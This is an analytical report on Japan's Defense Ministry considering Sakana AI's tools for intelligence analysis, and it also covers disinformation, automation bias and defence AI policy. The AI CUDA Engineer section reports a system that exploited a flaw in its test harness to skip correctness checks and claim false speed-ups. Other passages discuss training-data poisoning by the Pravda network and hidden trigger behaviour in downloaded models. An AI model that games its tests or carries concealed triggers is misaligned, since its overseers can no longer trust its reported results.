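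Adapting a model to one country's language doesn't necessarily solve this. *Friend or Foe* (2026) compared four downloadable models that developers had adapted from a shared base for different language communities. When asked in Russian about claims such as denials of atrocities at Bucha, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most firmly. The mix of training text and the form of the question mattered more than the model's nominal origin. A Japanese company would therefore have to test how its model handles Chinese propaganda in Chinese, even if the model does well in Japanese.

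### Material planted by an adversary

An adversary can publish false stories where AI developers collect training data or where a chatbot's search tool will find them. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data rather than to attract human readers.

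Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that monitors false news, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a peer-reviewed study, put 13 questions to four chatbots the following month, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. The study criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting some answers that included a warning about the claim.

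More recent tests still found many failures. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false news claims more than 28% of the time in January. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them. They failed less often than search engines, whose first page of results sometimes had nothing relevant except the false story. An analyst who switched from a chatbot to an ordinary search could therefore be worse off.

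But intelligence analysts ask the kind of question that chatbots answer badly. In the peer-reviewed study, nearly all the citations of Pravda sites were in answers to narrow questions that reputable sources hadn't covered, a situation researchers call a data void. If forty fishing boats gather off a small island one morning, the only detailed report may come from a local news site that an adversary set up a month earlier. NPR's questions were also easier in one way, because NewsGuard had already published or prepared fact-checks of the stories, while nobody will have fact-checked a report about that morning's boats.

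If the Headquarters used a downloadable model, an adversary who learned which model it was could download it too and rewrite a false story until the model accepted it. As with duplicate drone reports, the software should count five copies of one planted story as a single source.

### Why most alarms can be false

Software that looks for a hostile campaign can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose that 1,000 posts in a collection of one million belong to a campaign. A detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

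| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Campaign posts (1,000) | 950 | 50 |
| Ordinary posts (999,000) | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The detector flags 10,940 posts, but only 950 of them, or 8.7%, belong to the campaign. Most flags are false alarms because ordinary posts far outnumber campaign posts. If the campaign had produced 100,000 posts, 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A supplier's accuracy figures are therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how common campaign posts are.

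The detector is still useful for deciding what to read. At ten seconds each, a person could check the flagged posts in about 30 hours, roughly 1% of the time the whole collection would take. But reporting the raw count would be a mistake, because an official who read that a foreign government had placed 10,940 posts would think the campaign was eleven times its real size.

A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags to about 90%, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. The same condition applies to combining a microphone with a drone's camera.

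### Confident wording

A model's tone comes from its training text and from people's ratings of its answers, and neither reliably reflects the strength of the evidence. Assessments, encyclopedias and news reports mostly make claims without hedging, so a model that imitates them will present guesses the same way. The EBU and BBC's guide to AI assistants' errors lists an over-confident tone as a separate kind of failure.

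A warning doesn't help much if it comes too late in an answer. NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it, though a fake video had used the magazine's name. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI had found no official confirmation. An official who read only the opening would have seen a false story attributed to a respectable magazine.

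### When people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, and it can be just as harmful. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

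The Vincennes example comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026). *What is Human in Judgment* reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in a 2022 survey of nine countries, including Japan.

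In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustments for age, sex, skill at the task and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also took the test three years after the public, when people were more used to AI.

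Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total of 516 trials for the cadets is almost exactly the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). If they did count all those rounds, the figure includes cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer.

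The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of well-judged trust. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result also shows that a reassuring label can sway people with military training.

Intelligence analysts have more time than the cadets but less to check against. In the easier rounds, a cadet could compare the wings with a printed guide, but no guide shows what a foreign government intends. Better software may also make analysts less careful, since someone who has read fifty good summaries will probably read the next one faster. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose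 accuracy varied.

In its April 2026 report, the Defense Science and Technology Board expected national command to move towards AI proposing strategic options and people approving them. Making a person responsible for the decision protects against errors only if that person has the time and evidence to reject what the AI proposes.

### Human analysts make mistakes too

The ministry has to compare the software with its analysts' current work, which also contains errors. Analysts forget things, trust familiar sources too much and assume new events resemble old ones. Forecasting contests give some idea of how AI compares, because people and AI systems answer the same questions and the outcomes become known.

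Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score per question, where zero would mean a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---:|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
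| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good. However, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A buyer who picks an average system will therefore get much worse forecasts than the top-ten result suggests.

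The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models now probably match people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells such people's forecasts, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It argues that if an AI relies on market prices, its forecasts will move whenever the market moves, even if the market is overreacting.

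Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but *The copier line*, a separate analysis of the same benchmark, gives its objection some support. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. There is no market price for questions such as whether forty fishing boats are preparing a landing, so some of the bots' skill may not apply to the Headquarters' questions.

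### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI has already had to correct a claim about one of its systems. In February 2025 it presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run intensive calculations on Nvidia's chips. The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

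Outsiders couldn't reproduce the results. Clark (2025) recounts in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. The system had found a memory flaw in the test software that sometimes let it avoid the check for correct answers. Sakana AI admitted this in a statement the same month.

The system generated many versions of each kernel, measured them and kept the fastest. A kernel that skips the required computation is very fast, so selecting for speed led to cheating that nobody had to program. This kind of search tends to find any gap between what a test measures and what the tester wants.

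Sakana AI's researchers later measured the effect of such gaps in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public test. Its kernels were on average 3.13 times as fast as the standard code, but only 1.49 times once the researchers excluded tasks with loopholes. Some kernels that exploited loopholes had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The company then built a stricter test, with varied inputs and several ways of measuring time, on which its best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard code.

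The correction was thorough, but the original results still need to be treated with care. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) compared its work with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels only after screening those kernels for cheating.

Outsiders found the flaw because Sakana AI had published its kernels. They won't be able to inspect a system inside the Headquarters, so the ministry needs its own people to try to break it. The ministry also shouldn't let the supplier write the test used to decide whether the system works.

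### A test for the analysts' system

The ministry could run a useful test with twelve analysts in one working week. A team independent of Sakana AI would choose 24 past cases and turn each into a question with a known answer, such as "Did a foreign coastguard ship enter these waters within 48 hours?" All the events should be more recent than the model's training data. The team would give the analysts and the software only documents from before the outcome, and wouldn't show Sakana AI the cases.

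Most of the test cases should be ones in which no crisis occurred. If the team chose only famous crises, an analyst who always predicted trouble would get a perfect score, and the test would not measure false alarms.

Six analysts would use the tool on the first twelve cases and work without it on the rest, while the other six would do the reverse. Every case would then get six answers with the tool and six without. In four cases, two from each half, the team would insert an error into the tool's output, such as a naval vessel that no source mentions. That would give the analysts 24 chances to catch a mistake. The team would score these four cases separately, leaving 120 ordinary answers with the tool and 120 without.

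Analysts would answer with a probability, so the team could score accuracy and calibration together. An analyst is well calibrated if events they consider 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two analysts each predict that ten events will happen, and seven do. The analyst who gave every event a 70% chance gets a Brier score of (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21. The one who said 95% gets (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) ÷ 10, or about 0.27. Both were right equally often, but the second analyst's score is worse because of overconfidence. If the tool's assured tone made analysts overconfident, their Brier scores would get worse in the same way.

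The team would also record the time from question to finished answer, including checks, because a tool that saves 40 minutes of reading but adds 30 minutes of checking saves only 10 minutes.

A test of this size can detect only large effects on accuracy. If analysts were right 70% of the time without the tool and 75% with it, the five-point difference would have a margin of error of at least 11 points. Confirming a gain that small would take more than a thousand answers with the tool and as many without it. But a week of testing could still reveal a serious problem, such as analysts with the tool repeating the invented vessel in half of their 24 chances.

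The ministry should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. It might require the work to take a quarter less time with the tool, Brier scores to be no worse than without it, and at least 20 of the 24 inserted errors to be caught. The ministry would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the underlying model, and use new cases each time because the newer model's training data might include the old ones.

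## Why choose a Japanese start-up when American systems are available?

A good test result would show that Sakana AI's tool helps analysts, but not that it is a better choice than software other armed forces already use. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir makes for the US military. Maven combines information from many sensors, points out possible targets and helps staff decide how to attack them. The US military credits it with cutting the time between detecting and attacking a target from several hours to a few minutes, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System* (2026).

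Anduril, an American company that also builds drones, sells a similar system called Lattice. According to the Defense Science and Technology Board's April 2026 report, Lattice merges data from crewed and uncrewed vehicles into one shared map, assesses threats, proposes targets and passes the commander's decision to the weapons. Some of its AI recognises objects in images, and the rest estimates what the enemy intends, which targets matter most and how likely an operation is to succeed.

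### The case for buying American

Palantir and Anduril have a head start that Japan can't easily buy. American units began trying out their systems early, and the companies use what they learn from operations to improve the software. Japan's new joint command software, from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, enters use only at the end of fiscal 2026. A Japanese laboratory may write equally good algorithms, but soldiers won't yet have used them, and that use is how developers find many of the faults that matter. Similarly, the Board noticed that Japan wasn't far behind other countries in the basic technology for cheap general-purpose drones. The difference lay mostly in how those countries handled data and learned from use.

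Japan also expects to fight alongside the United States. In September 2026 the ministry published an analysis of the US and Israeli conflict with Iran. It found that the US military was making decisions much faster because AI helped to choose targets and means of attack. A ministry official warned that cooperation would be difficult if the SDF couldn't keep up, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026).

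The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't mean both forces need the same software. If American and Japanese staff both had to identify a ship before either side could fire, and the Americans needed 5 minutes while the Japanese needed 3 hours, neither could fire for 3 hours. A Japanese system that took 20 minutes would take four times as long as the American one, but it would still cut the delay Japan causes from 175 minutes to 15. The two systems do need a common way to exchange positions, identities and levels of confidence, and buying the same product is the easiest way to get one, though not the only way.

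An American system would probably also be available sooner. Sakana AI's research for DISTI runs until March 2028, and a finished product would come after that.

### The case for a Japanese system

Supporters of domestic AI talk about "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to develop, own and run important AI itself. The Board recommends a command system that Japan builds and manages, because command systems are central to decisions about national defence.

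Secrecy is part of the reason. To repair a fault in the system, an engineer may need records of what the sensors detected, how long the staff took to react and which plan they chose. Anyone who read those records would learn a lot about how Japan fights. With a foreign supplier, the ministry can either remove the sensitive parts first, which slows the repair, or let another country's engineers see them. The United States is Japan's ally, but allies negotiate with each other and don't share everything.

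The freedom to change the software matters at least as much. Anduril built Lattice's first models from simulations and research data that the US military supplied, and refined them with data from real use. These models may reflect American assumptions about, for example, how many aircraft a commander can spare. The GSDF would want the software to account for narrow roads, small islands and Japanese rules on the use of force. A foreign company could make those changes, but it would usually serve its largest customer first.

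A foreign government or company could also cut off Japan's access, a risk Ha raised in May 2025 when he called access to AI a possible bargaining chip. As a rough illustration, suppose an American system scores 100 points for usefulness and a Japanese one 60. A 5% chance that the American system is unavailable in a crisis would lower its average value to 95 points, still far above the Japanese system's 60. If Japan could choose only one, the Japanese system would be better only if the chance of a cut-off exceeded 40%.

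Having both systems is worth 98 points, because the Japanese one would fill in during the 5% of crises when the American one was unavailable. That is three points more than the American system alone, but it requires paying for a second system and works only if the staff have practised on it. If the Japanese system improved to 90 points, it would be the better single choice once the chance of a cut-off passed 10%. The risk of a cut-off is therefore a better argument for a backup than for a replacement, at least while the gap in quality is large.

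Military doctrine is a better example of the need for local work than language is, because much of the doctrine isn't on the internet for any model to learn. Foreign models can work well in Japanese, and an American one came first in JFinBench, Sakana AI's own test of Japanese financial knowledge. *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ha told the news site TechCrunch in November 2026 that downloadable models "are usually biased towards their creators" and may refuse questions about Japanese politics, which is a problem for an analyst who needs an answer about Taiwan.

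The ministry also has an economic motive. Its budget request for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026), describes defence spending as an investment that can help the Japanese economy grow. The ministry wants to buy advanced technology early so that companies have a dependable first customer. This could help an AI company survive, but it doesn't make the company's software better than Palantir's.

### A Japanese core or foreign technology first?

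The ministry is trying to use both Japanese and American systems. On 10 August 2026 Jiji Press reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government was considering Japanese AI as the core of the SDF's command and control system, with a link to advanced American AI. This would be the first use of AI in that system. In materials from the previous Friday, the ministry had warned that the SDF might fall behind in the speed and accuracy of its decisions and that gaps could open in its cooperation with the United States.

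In the budget request published three weeks later, however, the ministry plans to use existing foreign technology to get a system early, and to strengthen Japanese technology alongside it. The system would combine data, help select targets and show the current situation for the headquarters that commands joint operations by all three services.

These plans can fit together if the foreign system comes first and a Japanese core replaces or surrounds it later. Replacing it would be difficult once several hundred officers have trained on it and every radar feeds it data in that system's format. The ministry would have to retrain the officers and rebuild the connections, possibly during a tense year. These difficulties could easily make a temporary purchase permanent, but the ministry could reduce them by owning the data formats from the start and requiring every supplier to use them.

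The request also includes what the ministry calls an "AI orchestrator", a platform that controls several AI models and picks one for each task based on the task's difficulty and secrecy. In the case of the forty fishing boats, it might send a weather summary to a strong American model and keep an intercepted radio message on a Japanese machine. The two criteria often conflict. Working out whether an intercept is genuine is both hard and secret, so the strongest model may be unavailable for the question that needs it most.

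Neither project has a price yet. In a Japanese budget request, a ministry can list a project and leave the amount for later negotiations. The Ministry of Defense did so for projects that depend on revisions to the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program, all from December 2022. The government was still revising them in early September and plans to finish by the end of 2026. Until the new versions and the budget are out, the Japanese core remains an unfunded intention.

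AI comes first in the ministry's list of nine priorities, so the blank amounts don't mean that it is a low priority. DISTI's breakthrough research programme, which pays for Sakana AI's work for the GSDF, has no amount either. But the ministry did request ¥3 billion for tools to help the Defense Intelligence Headquarters predict changes in the international situation and in military activity. That is about nine times the reported price of the Headquarters contract.

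The ministry doesn't name a supplier for the foreign technology. Palantir and Anduril are the obvious candidates, because the Board uses both as examples of what American forces have and Japan lacks, but neither the Board's report nor the budget request mentions a Japanese order for Maven or Lattice. On this evidence, the two companies set the standard that a Japanese product has to meet, and they may be the first suppliers.

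### Secrets in an American cloud

Even a Japanese model needs computers to run on. The ministry has so far kept its most sensitive information on its own systems, but it is considering commercial cloud services, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Use of Cloud Services to Manage Defense Secrets* (2026). A cloud provider can quickly add computing power when satellites and drones send more data, and the cloud would make it easier to combine data from the three armed services and to add commercial AI.

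Only large American companies can currently meet the ministry's performance requirements, so a Japanese model could end up analysing Japanese secrets on machines that an American company operates. Encryption offers only partial protection. If the ministry keeps the keys, the provider can't read stored files, but an AI model usually has to work on readable data, which is held in the memory of the provider's machine during processing. Special processors can shield that memory, but the ministry then has to trust the company that designed them.

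American law also matters, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts order American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored in Japan. A company can challenge an order, and the ministry could hold the only encryption keys so that any data handed over would be unreadable, but owning the data centre would be simpler than relying on either protection.

The ministry wants to combine computers on its own premises with what it provisionally calls a "high-security sovereign cloud". Whether that name is accurate will depend on rules that the government's National Cybersecurity Office plans to set by the end of March 2027. The rules will apply to every government agency that handles classified information, and will cover where the data is kept, who has authority to manage the system and who can get access. Strict rules might require Japanese staff with security clearance,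 Japanese-held keys and the ability to keep running after losing contact with the provider's home country, while loose ones might require little more than a data centre in Japan.

### How independent are Sakana AI's models?

At Sakana AI's October 2026 symposium, Ha described three parts of AI sovereignty: training a model from scratch, adapting a model to Japanese values, and coordinating the world's best models with Japan's own. The company has products for the second and third parts, and both rely on other companies' models.

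Fugu, released in June 2026, is a language model specialised in coordinating other models. A customer sends it one request, as with any chatbot. Fugu selects models to work on it, assigns their tasks, has the results checked and combines them into one answer, according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*. The company's defence team has explored a Fugu-based agent for open-source intelligence and came fifth in DIVER OSINT CTF 2026, a contest in finding facts from public sources.

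Sakana AI says Fugu Max, a newer version, performs as well as the leading models without depending on any single vendor. This protects a customer if one company raises prices or goes bankrupt, but much less if a government cuts off access. If three American suppliers each had an independent 5% chance of dropping out, the chance of losing all three would be about one in 8,000. But one order from Washington could stop all three on the same day, so the chance of losing them all would then be the chance of that order.

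Sakana AI has also retrained the managing model using Gemma 4, a downloadable Google model, as its base, and found that it coordinated as well as before. The company links this work to Japanese customers' sovereignty requirements. The result suggests that Sakana AI can change the manager's base model with little loss in performance, which is useful if a customer objects to a particular country or licence. A Gemma-based Fugu could also run on the ministry's own machines with a set of approved downloadable models, but this setup would exclude the strong closed models that account for much of Fugu's appeal.

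Sakana AI makes Namazu, the adapted model, by taking downloadable models and training them further for the Japanese language, culture and business. Faisal says the original models come from Meta, an American company, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one. Guancha's *靠中国模型起家，日本AI独角兽谋划上市？* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, says Namazu uses Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both could be right, because Sakana AI released a trial version in March and a new generation later in the year, and it may have changed the base model in between. Guancha clearly likes the idea of a Japanese national champion running on Chinese technology, but by either account Namazu is at least partly based on Chinese models.

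A downloaded model can't send secrets to Beijing by itself, because it is a file of numbers that other software runs, and the ministry controls that software and the network. The developer can't switch it off either. But the developer may have trained it to avoid some subjects, or to behave differently when a particular phrase appears in its input, and nobody can reliably find such behaviour by inspecting the numbers. Sakana AI's further training may remove the obvious problems, such as a refusal to discuss Taiwan. An auditor looking for others would want the original training data, which developers of downloadable models rarely release in full.

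*Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Sakana AI will control Sawara's training data and methods because it will train the model from scratch. This control is the best argument for Sawara. Ha told TechCrunch that government agencies often want to audit the training data, customise the model and run it on their own premises, and that the small first version is meant for this. Training was due to start in November 2026, with the small model to follow in early 2027 and a larger one later. The company hasn't disclosed either model's size, design or test results.

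The table shows what each part would mean for Japan if foreign suppliers stopped cooperating:

| Part | Where it comes from | Effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models that Fugu calls | Foreign companies' servers | They stop at once, and Fugu has to manage with the rest |
| Downloaded models, including Namazu's base | Foreign companies | Existing copies keep working, but Japan gets no better ones |
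| Sawara | Sakana AI's own training | The finished model keeps working |
| AI processors | Mostly American designs | Existing machines keep working until they break or become too slow |

Ha admits that a domestic model won't end Japan's reliance on foreign AI. He has also called foundation models, the large general models that companies build their products on, one of the fastest-depreciating assets in history. If he is right, Sawara will need expensive successors every year or so, and a ministry that adopts it will depend on Sakana AI's ability to keep paying for them. Japan can replace a downloaded foreign model at almost no cost when a better one comes out. Sawara may therefore make sense only for secret tasks where knowing the model's history is worth some loss of quality.

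### A subsidiary for secret work

Sakana AI set up Sakana Defense K.K. on 27 November 2026 and says it wants to make defence and intelligence one of its core businesses. The company recruits researchers from around the world and gives them a lot of freedom, which suits a laboratory that publishes its ideas. But classified work requires a short list of vetted people, locked-down computers and a record of who opened which file. A separate subsidiary can meet these requirements with its own staff, network and rules, without imposing the same restrictions on researchers working on chatbots.

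The separation could make it harder to fix a model that fails on classified images. The subsidiary may not be able to show the parent's researchers the images or even describe the failure fully. It would then have to repair the model alone, while the parent kept improving the model on public data. Ren Ito, who runs the subsidiary, and Sato both come from the parent, so they can at least judge what the parent is able to fix.

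A subsidiary also doesn't change who owns the parent. In-Q-Tel and other American investors hold stakes in Sakana AI, but whether they can influence its defence work depends on their votes, board seats and rights to information. Reports in November that the company might list its shares in Tokyo or on the American Nasdaq exchange raised the same issue. Sakana AI denied planning to list soon, and Ha expects it to list eventually in Japan. Japanese law would then give the government some control, because foreign investors generally have to notify it before buying 1% or more of a listed company in a sensitive industry such as defence.

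### One candidate among several

In August, Jiji Press reported that a Sakana AI system had been suggested as a candidate for the SDF's command and control system. By the end of November, the company's model was "among candidates", according to *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit*. Neither article names the other candidates, the criteria or a date for the decision. Fujitsu, which has its own contract for AI that supports commanders, would be a natural rival.

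Being a candidate means people close to the decision take Sakana AI seriously. It isn't an order, and it doesn't mean one of the company's models has passed a military test. The DISTI and Headquarters contracts don't guarantee the next step. Faisal gives July 2026 as the date of a contract that matches the Headquarters project, so the company had been working with the analysts for only a few months when it founded its subsidiary.

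The articles also don't say which model is the candidate, and the choice would affect what the ministry gets. Sawara best fits the idea of a Japanese core, but nobody can test it yet. Namazu exists, but the ministry would have to explain why a model derived from a Chinese one belongs in a system for defending Japan. Fugu looks most like the AI orchestrator in the budget request, since both choose among several models. It would need to be adapted to sort tasks by secrecy as well as difficulty, and to withhold secrets from outside models even when they would give much better answers.

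Sakana AI is also moving closer to Palantir's business. In 2026 it introduced Aquarium, a platform for AI agents that support decisions using an ontology, which is a structured record of an organisation's people, objects and events and the links between them. An army's ontology might connect a damaged bridge to the units that planned to cross it and the fuel waiting on the other side. Palantir has built its products around the same idea for years. If the ministry buys a foreign system first, Sakana AI could still supply a model that runs inside it, but the Japanese model would be a component of that system rather than its core.

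## What limits apply to how the system is used?

Japanese law strictly limits the force the SDF can use, whichever company supplies its command software, but there are far fewer rules on the analysis that comes before force is used.

In Article 9 of its 1947 constitution, Japan renounces war and pledges never to maintain armed forces. Governments have long interpreted this as allowing the minimum force needed for self-defence, which is how they justify the SDF. Under their exclusively defence-oriented policy (*senshu bōei*), Japan uses force only in response to an attack, and no more than necessary.

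Article 9 doesn't restrict intelligence analysis, such as counting foreign warships or reading foreign newspapers, because it involves no use of force. But Article 9 makes the results more important, because the government has to know whether an attack has begun before it can respond legally. In the government's view, an attack begins when the enemy starts to carry it out, which may be before the first missile lands. If satellite images show crews fuelling missiles, a Japanese strike on the launchers might be lawful self-defence if an attack is already under way, but would be illegal if the crews are only holding an exercise. An error in the software's analysis of the images could therefore lead the government to violate the constitution unknowingly.

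### The Defense AI Vision

On 27 November 2026 the ministry published the Defense AI Vision, which updates its basic AI policy of July 2024. Defence minister Koizumi had earlier described it as guidelines for ministry staff and SDF personnel (*Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov*, 2026). It is therefore internal policy, which the ministry can change without approval from the Diet, Japan's parliament.

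The five principles, as listed in 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針* (2026), are roughly these:

1. Humans make the judgements and bear the responsibility.
2. The ministry uses AI responsibly, in line with laws and rules.
3. AI must be safe, reliable, transparent and accountable.
4. The ministry must be able to keep using the technology and data it needs, on its own terms.
5. Projects start from the needs of a mission, and the ministry introduces and improves AI quickly.

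Under the first principle, people decide what an AI system is for and what it may do, monitor it, and can intervene. The ministry also plans training against automation bias. Under the third principle, the ministry would keep testing systems after they enter use and revert to an earlier version if necessary. It would also keep records showing which data and processing influenced a decision, but only where this is technically possible and reasonable. That exception could be large, since nobody can fully trace how a language model produces a sentence.

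The 2024 policy required only that the ministry ensure "human involvement", but under the new policy "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). Kojima (2026), in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, still considers the 2024 policy more restrained. That policy treated AI as a way to solve particular problems, while the ministry now wants AI to change how Japan uses its defence capabilities. The new policy is firmer about human responsibility, but it also comes with much wider use of AI.

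The ministry also wants people to set limits on AI, supervise it according to its use and risk, and intervene when needed, rather than merely check its output. This could mean closer control of dangerous systems, but also that nobody checks each result from a system the ministry considers harmless.

The ministry wants AI in intelligence work to sort and compare large amounts of information and narrow down what people need to look at. People would make the final judgement about an opponent's intentions. Suppose 20 of 10,000 items matter, and the software picks out 200 items that include 18 of them. The analyst then makes the judgement without the other two and has no sign that they exist. Reading 200 of the 9,800 rejected items at random would give only about a 4% chance of finding at least one of them.

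Iwata, a researcher at the ministry's research institute, argues in *ジェンダー視点から捉える軍事AIと意思決定・リーダーシップ* (2026) that armed forces have to keep checking whose data an AI system uses, whose experience is missing from it, and who can object to its recommendations. A junior analyst may find it harder to contradict software that a general trusts than to contradict a colleague.

The ministry repeats that Japan has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. This is a statement of intent rather than a legal ban, and it does not rule out weapons that choose a target and wait for a person to approve it. No treaty bans these weapons either. 日本時事新聞 reports that countries recently failed to agree to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons and will keep working on a text until 2028.

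The ministry has not yet decided which stages of which missions will require people to supervise AI. It intends to settle this, along with budgets and dates, in a later implementation plan.

### How the ministry sorts AI research by risk

The ministry's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) sets more specific rules for research on equipment, which is ATLA's field. It covers machine-learning systems from the first concept to the end of research and development. It is mainly for prototypes and doesn't cover systems in service.

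Officials classify projects by whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive power in the system that the equipment belongs to. If it doesn't, the project is low-risk, and the people running it apparently check it themselves, according to ministry slides on the guideline.

If the output does affect such a function, reviewers, including legal experts, examine the concept to determine whether the system could be used lawfully and whether it would be a lethal weapon that works without any human involvement. The ministry cancels a project that fails. A project that passes counts as high-risk and goes to a technical review with seven requirements: clear human responsibility, operators who understand the system and don't rely on it too much, fairness, verifiability, reliability, safety, and compliance with the law.

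The ministry decides how to classify Sakana AI's work, but applying its question to some possible uses suggests these results:

| Possible use | Does the output affect a destructive function? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news for analysts at the Headquarters | No | Low risk, if the guideline applies at all |
| Describing pictures from an unarmed drone | No | Low risk |
| Choosing which places drones should check | Only if the drones are armed or guide weapons | Usually low risk |
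| Sending a ship's position straight to a missile unit's computer | Yes | Legal and policy review |

The Headquarters contract may fall outside the guideline because it covers a survey and a trial of office software rather than a prototype of military equipment. All four examples of the ministry's AI research in the slides concern unmanned vehicles.

This method sorts systems by how close they are to a weapon, not by how much harm a mistake could do. A report that wrongly describes an exercise as the start of a war could do far more damage than a faulty guidance system on one drone. Yet the analysis tool used to produce that report would probably count as low-risk, so it would not get the technical review that checks for excessive reliance, one of the most likely problems with such a tool.

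Japan has also endorsed an American-led political declaration on military AI, which 58 countries had joined by December 2024. It covers military AI in general, including training against automation bias, but it isn't legally binding.

The Japan Times points out two weaknesses in the guideline. Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, which makes objectivity hard to ensure. The screening also depends on how much companies disclose about AI data that they regard as their intellectual property. Outside experts only advise the ministry, which makes the decision.

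### What Sakana AI rules out

Sakana AI's own defence policy excludes mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from the scope of its business. The policy refers to a dispute in the United States, where the AI developer Anthropic said in early 2026 that its contracts with the Department of Defense should not include either use. The policy applies to all current and future subsidiaries, so it covers Sakana Defense K.K.

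Sakana AI's commitment on weapons is firmer than its commitment on surveillance. The company says it uses technical design and contract terms to prevent its products from becoming a means for "the autonomous use of lethal force". It mentions no such measures against mass surveillance and doesn't define "mass". The weapons commitment covers only weapons that operate without any human involvement, so software that proposes a target for an officer to approve could comply.

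For everything else, Sakana AI relies on Japanese law, which it says restrains the SDF in practice as well as on paper. It cites a 2015 provision that lets the SDF protect the equipment of American and other friendly forces. The SDF has done this every year since 2017 without harming anybody with its weapons. However, the provision excludes places with ongoing fighting, so few people would have expected casualties.

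Sakana AI also says the 2015 security laws codified the exclusively defence-oriented policy. But those laws widened the circumstances in which Japan can fight by adding the "survival-threatening situation" that Takaichi mentioned in her answer about Taiwan.

The company also cites the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology as a safeguard. Under these principles, the government screens the destination and use of defence exports. They don't limit what the GSDF does with software in Japan, but they would matter if Sakana AI sold its products abroad. The principles are government policy, and the government revised them during the parliamentary session that ended in July 2026.

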